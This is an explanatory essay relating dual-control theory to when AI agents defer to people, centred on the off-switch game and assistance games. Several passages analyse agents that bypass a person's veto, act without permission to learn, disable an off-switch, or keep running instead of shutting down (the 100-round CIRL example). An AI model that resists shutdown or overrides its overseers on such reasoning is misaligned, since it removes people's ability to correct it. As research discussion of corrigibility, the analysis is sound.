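# Certainty-equivalent, cautious and actively probing controllers as models of when AI agents defer to people

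## Three ways to control a system that is not fully known

In control theory, a feedback controller measures a system such as a furnace, a ship or a paper machine, compares the measurement with a target, and chooses an input that moves the system towards the target. Engineers usually find out beforehand how the system responds to inputs. Dual control deals with systems whose workings the controller does not fully know at the start. Each input to such a system both moves it and produces a measurement that carries information about how it responds. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum set out the problem in 1960 and called it dual because these two effects conflict. Large inputs are the most informative, but they also tend to push the system off target.

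An AI system that works for a person may not know what the person wants, just as a controller may not know how a machine responds. It can act on its best guess, hold back because the guess is poor, or accept some loss to learn more. Control engineers have studied these three policies for decades as approximations to Feldbaum's problem, and their results offer a model of when an AI agent will obey, wait, ask, go ahead alone or do nothing. The results already give some reason to doubt the obvious guess that an agent that ignores its uncertainty never defers to the person, one that is cautious about uncertainty defers too much, and one that acts in order to learn falls somewhere in between.

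### An exact answer that is out of reach

In principle, dynamic programming solves Feldbaum's problem. One starts from the last decision and works backwards, choosing at each stage the input that minimises the present loss plus the expected loss from everything after it. Later losses depend on what the controller will know by then, so its knowledge has to be part of the state. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, calls the resulting state a "hyperstate", a probability distribution over everything the controller cannot see. A solution must assign a loss to every possible distribution, and even storing such a function is a major problem. By his account, the intensive interest of the 1960s ended in despair. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, trace the difficulty to the way minimisations and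 averages alternate, so that neither can be finished before the other. The optimum is easy enough to characterise, as Wittenmark (1995) remarks in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, but it is hard to compute, so engineers have produced many approximations instead.

The smallest example that shows the difficulty comes from Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*:

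x′ = ax + bu + noise

Here *x* is the present state, a number the controller tries to keep at zero, *x*′ is the state one step later, and *u* is the input. The coefficient *a* is known, but the gain *b*, which sets how strongly the input acts, is unknown. The controller's belief about *b* is a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*. The noise has mean zero and variance *Q*. The loss at each step is *x*′² + *Uu*², where *U* sets the penalty on using the input.

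A certainty-equivalent controller puts the estimate *m* in the place of *b* and computes the input that would be best if the estimate were true:

u = −amx/(U + m²)

The variance *v* appears nowhere in this law. A cautious controller minimises the expected cost of the next step under the whole belief. The average of *b*² is *m*² + *v*, so the variance enters the denominator and shrinks the input:

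u = −amx/(U + v + m²)

Åström's name for this is one-step control, and it is exactly optimal when only one step remains. After the input, the controller observes *x*′ and updates its belief about *b*. The variance left over is

v′ = vQ/(u²v + Q)

which depends on the input. A large *u*, in either direction, leaves little variance, and an input of zero leaves all of it.

The two laws can give very different results. Take *a* = 1, *x* = 1, *m* = 1, *v* = 100, *Q* = 1 and *U* = 0. The belief is so vague that *b* is almost as likely to be negative as positive. The certainty-equivalent controller applies −1, which would bring the state to zero if *b* were 1. Its expected cost is 101, of which 100 comes from the uncertain gain and 1 from the noise, compared with 2 for doing nothing. But the variance falls from 100 to 0.99, so a typical error in the estimate drops from about 10 to about 1. The cautious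 controller applies −0.0099, with an expected cost of 1.99, only 0.01 less than doing nothing. It learns almost nothing about *b*, and the variance afterwards is still 99.

At the next step the cautious controller faces almost the same belief, so its input is again tiny. Engineers call this turn-off, a term already in use by the time of Wittenmark's (1971) *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. Klenske and Hennig point out that in the limit of very large *v*, the input goes to zero and the variance stays the same, so the controller neither acts nor learns. When *v* is finite, noise can end turn-off by chance. If noise carries the state from 1 to 10, the same cautious law produces an input of −0.099, which is enough to halve the variance to about 50. In a university lecture, *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel (2025) calls such learning "accidental". It cannot happen when *m*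 is exactly zero, because the cautious input is then zero whatever the state is.

Neither law includes a plan to learn. Such a plan needs at least two steps, and even with two, the expected cost can't be calculated exactly. The second input follows the cautious law, using the mean and variance updated after the first measurement. Both are fractions with the first input in the denominator, and the new mean also depends on the true value of *b* and on the noise. Calculating the expected total cost means squaring all of this and then averaging it, and no closed formula exists for the average. Klenske and Hennig computed it by random sampling for their example. The best first input lay on either side of zero, so some movement in either direction was better than none.

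### What a probe is worth

In a version of the problem simple enough to solve by hand, *b* is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, the state starts at *x* = 3 with *a* = 1, there is no noise, and the penalty on inputs is negligible but not zero. The mean of *b* is 0, so the certainty-equivalent and cautious laws both give an input of zero. They keep doing so because a zero input provides no information about *b*. The state stays at 3, and each step adds a penalty of 9, for a total of 45 over five steps.

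If the controller applies 0.1 instead, the state moves to 3.1 or 2.9, at a cost of 9.61 or 8.41, for an average of 9.01. Either result reveals the sign of *b*, so the next input takes the state to zero, where it remains. The total cost over the five steps is about 9.

Whether probing is sensible depends on how many steps remain. With one step left, the probe only adds to the loss, though slightly (9.01 against 9). With two steps left, knowing *b* after the first saves 9, and with five steps left it saves 36. A controller that plans ahead should accept an extra loss of up to those amounts to learn *b*, and this limit rises with the number of later decisions that will use the answer. The example favors probing because, without noise, even the smallest probe reveals *b*.

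In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) compared controllers over two periods on a system of the same form, plus a constant push. They used seven parameter settings and simulated each first input 10,000 times. Besides the certainty-equivalent and cautious laws, they tested two learning algorithms by other economists and a probing controller of their own, which splits the expected cost into three terms. The first is the cost if the estimates were true. The second, the caution term, rises with the size of the input in the setting they plot, because a large input through an imperfectly known gain makes the next state less predictable. The third, the probing term, falls as the input grows, because a larger input improves later estimates. The controller searches for the input that minimizes the sum. Bar-Shalom and Tse found the true optimum by brute-force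 simulation.

| Setting | Certainty-equivalent: first input / cost | Cautious: first input / cost | Probing: first input / cost | Optimum: first input / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.53 / 18.16 | 1.71 / 17.24 | 1.33 / 17.35 | 1.63 / 17.23 |
| II | 5.30 / 17.18 | 2.69 / 12.53 | 2.00 / 12.65 | 2.46 / 12.50 |
| III | 5.30 / 18.47 | 2.69 / 14.55 | 2.04 / 15.07 | 2.85 / 14.54 |
| IV | 0 / 24.10 | 0 / 24.10 | 2.40 / 18.70 | 1.67 / 17.60 |
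| V | 1.51 / 2.11 | 0.77 / 1.89 | 0.58 / 1.93 | 0.89 / 1.88 |
| VI | 1.25 / 1.56 | 0.62 / 1.41 | 0.55 / 1.42 | 0.70 / 1.41 |
| VII | 0.34 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.63 | 0.08 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.61 |

In setting IV the mean of *b* is zero, as in the hand-worked example. There the certainty-equivalent law, the cautious law and both rival learning algorithms applied no input, and the probing controller cut the control cost by 22 percent. In the other six settings the cautious law did better than the probing controller, and in setting VII so did certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the cautious law's good results to the short horizon and to accidental learning, because even a cautious input reveals something about *b* when its mean is not zero. So this experiment supports probing in only one of seven settings, the one where none of the other controllers would have produced any information.

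The table also shows that a controller that learns on purpose does not always sit between the other two. The optimal first input lies between the cautious and the certainty-equivalent one in settings III, V and VI, is smaller than both in I and II, and is larger than both in IV and VII. (In I and II the cautious law's cost is within 0.3 percent of the best possible, so the difference matters little there.) Ritschel's lecture covers all three controllers with a single formula that has a parameter ρ. For the small system above, with no penalty on the input, it reduces to *u* = −*amx*/(*m*² − ρ*v*). Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious law, and setting it to 0 gives certainty equivalence. A small positive ρ, with ρ*v* below *m*², gives an active learner whose inputs are larger than those of both other controllers.

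Most probing controllers in practice are simpler than Bar-Shalom and Tse's, although theirs was practical to compute even then. A run with a three-dimensional state, six unknown parameters and twenty periods took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108. Ritschel lists simpler fixes to the cautious law: forbid inputs below a minimum size, cap the remaining uncertainty, add a penalty for uncertainty to the objective, or superimpose a test signal. All of these produce information without needing to calculate its value. A test signal of fixed size degrades control as much on the last step, when the result can no longer be used, as on the first.

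The optimal policy also depends on whether a controller is judged by its average or its worst-case performance. All the figures so far are averages over a belief. In worst-case design, an adversary picks the unknown parameters and the disturbances, and exact solutions now exist for a few such problems. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives one for systems with a single input. The optimal policy adds a random component to its input while data are insufficient, then becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller once they suffice. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) finds the same switch and gives an explicit threshold for trusting the estimate. But *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion when the aim is to minimize the highest peak of the state. Any nonzero input applied before information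 exists raises the guaranteed worst peak by at least the size of the input times the width of the parameter uncertainty. The optimal controller in that problem does nothing until something happens, so inaction under uncertainty is not always turn-off.

### When the best estimate is enough

In some problems, a controller can ignore uncertainty without performing any worse. The textbook case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, in which the system is linear with known coefficients, the cost is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian, and the only unknown is the exact state, which the controller measures through noisy sensors. The separation theorem, which Åström states, gives the optimal input as a fixed multiple of the best estimate of the state, and a standard algorithm, the Kalman filter, supplies the estimate. Uncertainty about the state raises the expected cost by the same amount whatever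 the controller does, because the controller's input does not affect the error in the estimate.

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a small example of how this fails. If the sensor's noise is the same everywhere, staying at position 0 and moving to position 2 yield the same information. If the noise variance is 1 + *x*², staying yields about 0.55 nats (a unit of information) and moving yields about 0.17. When noise depends on position, the controller's choice of where to go also affects how much it learns, just as walking closer to a sign makes it easier to read.

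Bar-Shalom and Tse had turned this into a theorem in 1974. An input has a dual effect if it changes both the state and the error that will remain in the estimate of the state. For linear systems with quadratic cost, the theorem held that certainty equivalence is optimal for all cost weights if and only if the input does not affect the variance of that error. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) found a mistake in the "only if" half. In their counterexample, the initial estimate of the state is zero, and the next measurement shows only whether the state is positive or negative. This measurement is most informative when both results are equally likely, and an input of zero keeps them equally likely. The certainty-equivalent input is also zero. Certainty equivalence is therefore optimal even though the input affects what the controller will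 learn, because the certainty-equivalent input is also the most informative one.

Derpich and Yüksel replaced the old condition with a weaker one, which requires only that the estimation error stay the same across some set of policies that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. The error can therefore change under inputs that no sensible controller would use. In one of their examples, a sensor works perfectly while the state is within bounds and becomes noisy outside them. A large enough input would push the state out of bounds and cause a dual effect, but a good controller always keeps the state within them.

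Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, place the condition on the cost instead of the estimate. In their model an input *u* produces a measurement θ*u* plus noise, with θ unknown, so every nonzero input reduces the variance of the belief about θ and the 1974 condition fails. They assume that the certainty-equivalent input minimises the present cost. They show that this input stays optimal when the future cost is included, whenever the expected future cost is the same for every input, even though inputs differ in what they reveal about θ. Under mild regularity conditions, the expected future cost is the same for every input exactly when the future cost *J*, as a function of the belief's mean *m* and variance *P*, satisfies the heat equation, in which the rate of change of *J* with *P* equals half its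 second derivative in *m*.

A quadratic example illustrates this. Let *J* = *m*² + λ*P*, where *m* is the mean of the estimate and *P* its variance. A measurement that reduces the variance by η lowers the second term by λη. But it will also shift the mean by an amount that can't be predicted in advance, which raises the expected value of *m*² by exactly η. At λ = 1 the two effects cancel and certainty equivalence is optimal. Learning lowers expected *J* when λ is above 1 and raises it when λ is below 1, so in the second case the best input is smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. Another example penalizes variance only above a threshold, so once the variance is low enough, the controller gains nothing from learning more and can act on its estimate. The theorem covers only one step of the backward calculation, and whether its condition holds at every step of a real problem remains open.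 Still, it gives a reason not to assume that an agent that doesn't investigate has failed to notice its uncertainty.

### When the unknown is what a person wants

Now suppose the controller knows how the machine works but not what the target is. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) treats an industrial version of this problem, in which the best operating point is unknown. The expected squared distance from the target equals the squared distance from the current estimate of the target plus the variance of that estimate. Minimizing the first term favors going where the target probably is, while minimizing the second favors inputs that will show where it is. The algebra is the same for a target that a person has in mind, though the paper itself does not involve a person.

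When the variance of the present estimate adds the same cost whatever the agent does, the cautious law is identical to the certainty-equivalent one. Caution arose in the first example because the input multiplied the unknown gain and the cost then squared the product. Many descriptions of human preference lack that feature. If an action is worth θ to the person, and the agent's belief about θ averages +1, the action has an expected value of +1 whether the spread of the belief is 0.1 or 100. An agent that only maximises expected reward one step ahead therefore has no reason to be cautious. To make it cautious, its objective must include something more, such as a penalty on uncertainty or a rule that judges actions by their worst plausible outcome.

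Reward learning means inferring what a person values from orders, choices, ratings or corrections. An early version is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) describes as looking for a reward function that explains an agent's observed behaviour. Some reward learning methods keep a probability distribution over reward functions, while others keep only a point estimate, a single best guess with no record of how uncertain it is. An agent that has only a point estimate is certainty-equivalent by construction, because it has no variance to respond to.

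The assistance game goes further by making the robot's ignorance part of the problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive identical payoffs. The payoffs depend on a parameter θ that only the human observes, though both know the prior distribution from which it was drawn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) treats "assistance game" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" as synonyms. The 2016 paper also proves that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem with a hidden state. This has the same structure as Feldbaum's problem, in which the unknown is part of the state and the agent plans over its beliefs. A robot that solved the game exactly would probe whenever the information was worth more than the payoff lost by probing. But an exact solution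 requires the kind of computation that control engineers found intractable in the 1960s, so real systems will probably approximate it, and the approximations will probably affect their behaviour.

Assisting a person raises issues that estimating a furnace's gain does not. The human in an assistance game can choose actions because they are informative. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* has a learner that actively seeks information from a human it does not control. Fickinger and colleagues study a robot that serves several people at once, some of whom may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

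Deferring here means letting a person's judgement decide. An agent can defer by obeying an order, by leaving a veto in place and waiting before it acts, or by asking. The second form is the subject of the well-known off-switch result, which is that an agent has reason to leave its off-switch working only while it is unsure what the person wants. In all three forms, a different judgement by the person would have changed the outcome, which distinguishes deferring from doing nothing. The cautious controller with its input of −0.0099 is not deferring, because the result would have been the same even if a person beside it had held a firm view about the right input. When an agent stalls out of uncertainty, the outcome is whatever happens when nobody acts.

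This already weakens the link between the control laws and deference. A certainty-equivalent agent can obey every order, because it treats each order as evidence and updates the estimate it acts on. It also loses nothing by ignoring its uncertainty if corrections arrive whatever it does and it can act on them without extra penalty. In that case, its actions have no dual effect. Uncertainty starts to matter when the agent must wait or ask to receive a correction.

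Deferring to a person may not benefit them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility, meaning that an agent stays responsive to human intervention, is logically independent of net benefit to humans, so an agent can have either property without the other.

The nearest precedent for this comparison is *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), which applies dual control to robots that interact with people. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) notes that the incentives to let a human correct an agent closely resemble the incentives to request information in active learning, but leaves this for further work. *Out of Control* (2025) argues more generally that AI alignment needs formal control theory. Two brief searches found no one who had compared the three control laws with obeying, waiting and asking,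 so the analogy here is original, though still tentative.

### Three tests

How much an AI agent defers or learns does not show which controller it resembles. In the first example, the certainty-equivalent controller learned far more than the cautious one, though it did not choose any action in order to learn. Three questions distinguish the controllers better.

1. Does the agent's behaviour change with its uncertainty when its best estimate stays the same? Hold *m* at 1 in the small system and raise *v* from 0 to 100. The certainty-equivalent input stays at −1 while the cautious one shrinks from −1 to −0.0099.
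2. Does the agent pay for information, by choosing an option that is worse for the present because of what it will reveal? The probe of 0.1 costs an extra 0.01 and has no other purpose.
3. Does it pay more when the answer will serve more decisions? In the same example the most that the answer is worth rises from 9 with two steps left to 36 with five.

| Test | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Probing, with planning |
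|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes with uncertainty at a fixed best estimate | No | Yes, it does less | Yes |
| Pays for information | No | No | Yes |
| Pays more when the answer serves more decisions | No | No | Yes |

The third question is needed to identify controllers that probe by rote. A controller that adds a fixed test signal, or asks one question before every job, gives up some immediate performance to get information, so it passes the second test. But it gives up the same amount whether it will use the answer once or a thousand times.

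A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, because a controller can fail the second test and still be the best one for its problem. Two controllers that could do so are the one in Wang and colleagues' threshold example, which rationally ignores its remaining uncertainty, and the worst-case optimum in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, which does not probe, for sound reasons. The tests are also harder to apply to an AI agent than to an equation, because an experiment must be designed with some care to change the agent's uncertainty without also changing its best estimate. In many published studies, the two change together.

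An agent can also defer for reasons other than uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives its assistant a separate reward for keeping the off-switch reachable, and proves that in a single-step setting the assistant waits and preserves the switch where simply maximising expected reward would fail. Such an agent could be certain of what the person wants and still preserve the person's veto. It would look deferential in any one encounter. The first test is the most likely to distinguish it from an agent that defers because it is uncertain, since its waiting should continue unchanged as its uncertainty goes to zero.

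## The off-switch game played by each controller

The smallest model of deference contains a single decision. A robot that works for a person is considering an action, such as booking her a hotel room, but does not know whether she would want it. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this model in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when a robot has a reason to leave its off-switch working. Taking the action at once stands for anything that bypasses the person, including disabling the switch.

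The action is worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be positive or negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. They have the same payoff, which makes this a small assistance game and gives the robot no stake of its own in staying on. The robot will wait for her decision if it expects that decision to be better for her than its own.

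Write π(*U*) for the probability that she lets an action worth *U* go ahead. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

In this model, a rational person approves the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. The paper's main theorem is that Δ is never negative when the person is rational, and is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative. The proof is that waiting for a rational person's decision yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is better than acting whenever *U* is negative and better than switching off whenever *U* is positive.

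Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem on the value of information, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, credits to a 1967 paper by Good. An agent that maximises expected utility, and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, never expects to do worse by learning something before it chooses, provided that the learning itself doesn't lower its utility. In the game, the information is the person's decision, which reveals the sign of *U*.

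Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7 on average, because the person stops the action when it would be worth −20 to her, so Δ is 7 − 1 = 6.

### The veto seen from a point estimate

A certainty-equivalent agent replaces *U* with its mean, +1. A rational person would approve an action worth +1, so the agent also values waiting at 1, and the two options tie. If waiting loses any value, or if there is any chance that she will veto a good action by mistake, the agent acts whatever she wants. It leaves out the 6 points that her veto adds, because an agent that takes *U* to be +1 cannot foresee a justified veto. If the odds were 0.6 and 0.4, the mean would be −2 and the agent would switch itself off whatever she wanted, though waiting would be worth 6.

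Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found the same with robots that learn preferences from data. The person first reveals some of her choices between pairs of options, such as different amounts of butter in a risotto, and the robot fits a model of her utility to those choices. It then decides whether to replace what she has now with something new, leave things alone, or let her decide. Her choices include some random error. They simulated 1,000 such games, each with 30 comparisons. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Three others, which kept a probability distribution approximated with varying accuracy, did defer. Their results differed little, so a rough estimate of the uncertainty worked nearly as well as an accurate one.

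Benavoli and colleagues also prove that when communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that designers should not estimate a person's utility with a model that gives no measure of its uncertainty, such as an ordinary neural network. They also equate not deferring with disabling the off-switch. That fits a robot that goes ahead regardless, but these robots could also choose to do nothing, which does not amount to disabling the switch.

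### People who make mistakes

Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 20 = 7 − 13*e*

Acting is still worth 1, and waiting is worth more only when *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 percent. Above that rate, a veto is such weak evidence that an agent that received one would still expect the action to do more good than harm.

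*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the person's error rate to differ between good and bad actions, and its formula works for any belief about *U*. If she wrongly vetoes a good action with probability *v* and wrongly approves a bad one with probability *w*, waiting in the example is worth 7(1 − *v*) − 6*w*. Wrong approvals alone cannot make waiting worse than acting, because even if she approves everything, the agent's expected payoff is 1, the same as if it had acted. Wrong vetoes can make waiting worse because they block good actions, and if she vetoes everything, waiting is worth 0. So when waiting carries no penalty of its own, the agent has a reason to bypass her only if it expects her to block actions she would have liked.

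Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The person approves an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a worse judge. With β = 10, she would veto the good action 27 percent of the time and approve the bad one 12 percent of the time, and waiting would be worth about 4.4. Their extreme example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

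Confidence reduces both the gain from waiting and the number of mistakes that the agent will tolerate. With the payoffs fixed at +10 and −20, the figures are:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, rational person | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
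| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of *U* has no incentive to wait. But to be certain of *U*, it must know more than her tastes. It might know exactly what she values in a hotel and still not know that this one is next to a building site. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if she knows about the site, the agent has a reason to ask her.

Some of a person's apparent mistakes come from the way the agent collects its data. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options she cannot rank. She may pick at random and pick differently next time. A robot that assumes she can always rank her options will treat the reversal as an error, which weakens its reason to defer to her on anything else.

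### When asking has a price

Waiting is not probing if the agent gives up nothing by it. Suppose instead that asking reduces the payoff by 8, through delay and use of the person's time. For a single decision, asking yields 7 − 8 = −1, which is worse than acting. If two decisions depend on the same unknown, one question settles both and yields 14 − 8 = 6, against 2 for acting twice. An agent that considers only the current decision will not ask in either case. An agent that plans ahead asks when there are two decisions, and would accept a reduction of up to 6 for each decision that the answer will settle.

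This assumes that the agent can learn *U* only by asking. Suppose it could also take the action once and learn from her reaction whether she was pleased. The first action would yield 1 on average, and the second decision, made with full knowledge, would yield 7. The total of 8 beats the 6 from asking, so the agent's best experiment is to act without permission, and it probes without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, as an important limitation of their model, that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off-switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that deference depends on where else the agent can get the information, as well as on how well its uncertainty matches the evidence. In the example, asking is better only if it reduces the total payoff by less than 6.

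Planning over many rounds can also weaken obedience. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a game of 100 rounds with two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game the robot would comply, because it has learned that the action is bad. With 99 rounds left, it expects to do better by staying on, doing nothing this round, and proposing the other action next. The problem goes away if the person has a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still shuts the robot down, it can infer that she sees nothing to gain from its other action either.

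Freedman and Gleave also describe a household robot that asks for permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. A robot that considers how much its questions burden its owner will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving her the chance to stop it. They doubt that this is a fault. In their examples, robots that disobey usually pause or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected.

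### Why caution needs an added assumption

The expected payoff is linear in *U*, so an agent that averages over its whole belief values acting at +1, just as the certainty-equivalent agent does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the general result that if an agent cannot learn more about its reward, replacing its distribution over rewards with the mean does not change its behavior.

The two agents behave differently only if one of them counts on the veto, meaning that it expects the person's decision to depend on *U*. An agent that does not count on the veto treats her decision much as it would treat a power cut, as an event unrelated to *U*. If it expects her to approve 70 percent of the time whatever *U* is, it values waiting at 0.7 and acting at 1, so it acts.

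A simple way to make an agent cautious is to score each option by its expected payoff minus *k* times its standard deviation. In the original example, *U* has a standard deviation of about 13.7, so acting scores 1 − 1.37 = −0.37 when *k* = 0.1. A rational veto removes the loss of 20 and leaves outcomes of 10 and 0. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is about 4.6, so waiting scores 6.54.

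| Agent | Acting | Switching off | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 1 | 0 | 1 | Tie; acts if waiting costs anything |
| No penalty, ignores what a veto means | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Acts |
| No penalty, counts on the veto | 1 | 0 | 7 | Waits |
| *k* = 0.1, ignores what a veto means | −0.37 | 0 | −0.45 | Switches itself off |
| *k* = 0.1, counts on the veto | −0.37 | 0 | 6.54 | Waits |

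The penalised agent that ignores the meaning of a veto corresponds to a controller in turn-off. It does nothing, but it has not deferred to anyone, and the person would have wanted the action 70 percent of the time. The agent that counts on the veto waits, but it would have waited without the penalty too. Unlike the rest, the agents that wait expect her decision to be informed.

The penalty can make an agent defer too much when asking lowers utility. If the odds change to 0.95 and 0.05 and asking lowers utility by 2, acting is worth 8.5 on average and asking is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, so an agent without a penalty acts. With *k* = 1, acting scores 8.5 − 6.5 = 2.0 and asking scores 7.5 − 2.2 = 5.3, so the agent asks and gives up 2 for information worth 1. The agent switches from acting to asking at a *k* of about 0.23, so with *k* = 0.1 it would still act. *U* is the person's utility, which in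 expected-utility theory already reflects her attitude to risk. The penalty counts that attitude twice, so her dislike of risk doesn't justify the extra question.

A designer who exaggerates the agent's uncertainty runs into a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy reading of the person's preference. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the reading justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less valuable, especially when it had more actions to choose among. A robot that gives too little weight to what it has learned about the person's preference proposes the wrong actions, and the person can veto a bad proposal without that producing a better one.

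### Agents that refuse free information

A larger penalty does not always bring more deference. With *k* = 2 in the original example, waiting scores 7 − 9.2 = −2.2, so the agent switches itself off, even though asking does not reduce the payoff and the person never errs. The formula penalizes the spread between 0 and 10 as a risk, although neither outcome is worse for her than switching off.

Subtracting a standard deviation is a crude way to represent caution, but Neth argues that better-regarded theories can also lead an agent to refuse free information. One is risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent give special weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent sometimes prefers not to receive information because it might be misleading. Theories for agents with imprecise probabilities can have the same effect. Designers could have good reasons to build either kind of agent, since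 both seem suited to situations where mistakes are serious or probabilities are unclear, but they would lose the guarantee that the agent prefers to hear from the person.

Neth's other example is an agent that maximises expected utility but is not certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. If the agent has any doubt that it will update by Bayes's rule, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information. This shows that exceptions exist, though not that they are common. Neth replies that a single exception could be catastrophic if the agent's action is irreversible.

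Misleading signals are a more ordinary problem. In Neth's example, an assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Proposing it to her first is worth 40.5 if she answers with perfect reliability, because she would refuse only in the worst tenth of cases. But Alice might misspeak, deceive herself, or say no for strategic reasons. If her answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, the value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41ε, and the assistant does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent.

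The assistant in this example still values learning. With an error rate of 2 percent, it would be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then act as it liked, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent that asks and then ignores the answer has not deferred, because deferring requires it to give up the freedom to choose what to do next.

Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior belief should not defer to a person whose signals are less reliable than its own judgement. But the game was appealing because designers would not need to specify a person's values correctly, since an uncertain agent would let her correct it. If the agent's deference depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. For example, with the earlier payoffs, suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that an action is good when it is good only 70 percent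 of the time, and the agent knows that the person errs in 5 percent of cases. The agent acts, because at that level of confidence it would wait only if the person erred in at most about 2 percent of cases. Acting is worth 1 on average, while waiting would have been worth 6.35.

### What the agent knows and the person does not

The person in the original game knows everything that matters to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when each side knows something that the other does not. In one of their examples an assistant has written code to delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code is the legacy kind, which suits version 1.0, or the modern kind, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and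 running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and approve on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, because legacy code does little harm on the wrong system and she can still veto modern code when it would crash the computer. So under the best policy the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and the assistant is unsure of the result.

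Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can defer less to a better-informed person. In a variant of the example, the operating system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person knows only the first digit, the assistant does best by always waiting, and its expected payoff is 1. When she knows the full version number, it does best by running one type of code without asking and waiting with the other, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. The extra detail lets her judge the second type of code perfectly if the assistant brings her only that type.

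In these plans, when the assistant waits, a person who knows its policy can also infer which code it has. But the odd result does not require this inference, since Garber and colleagues obtained it again with a person who ignores what the assistant's choice reveals.

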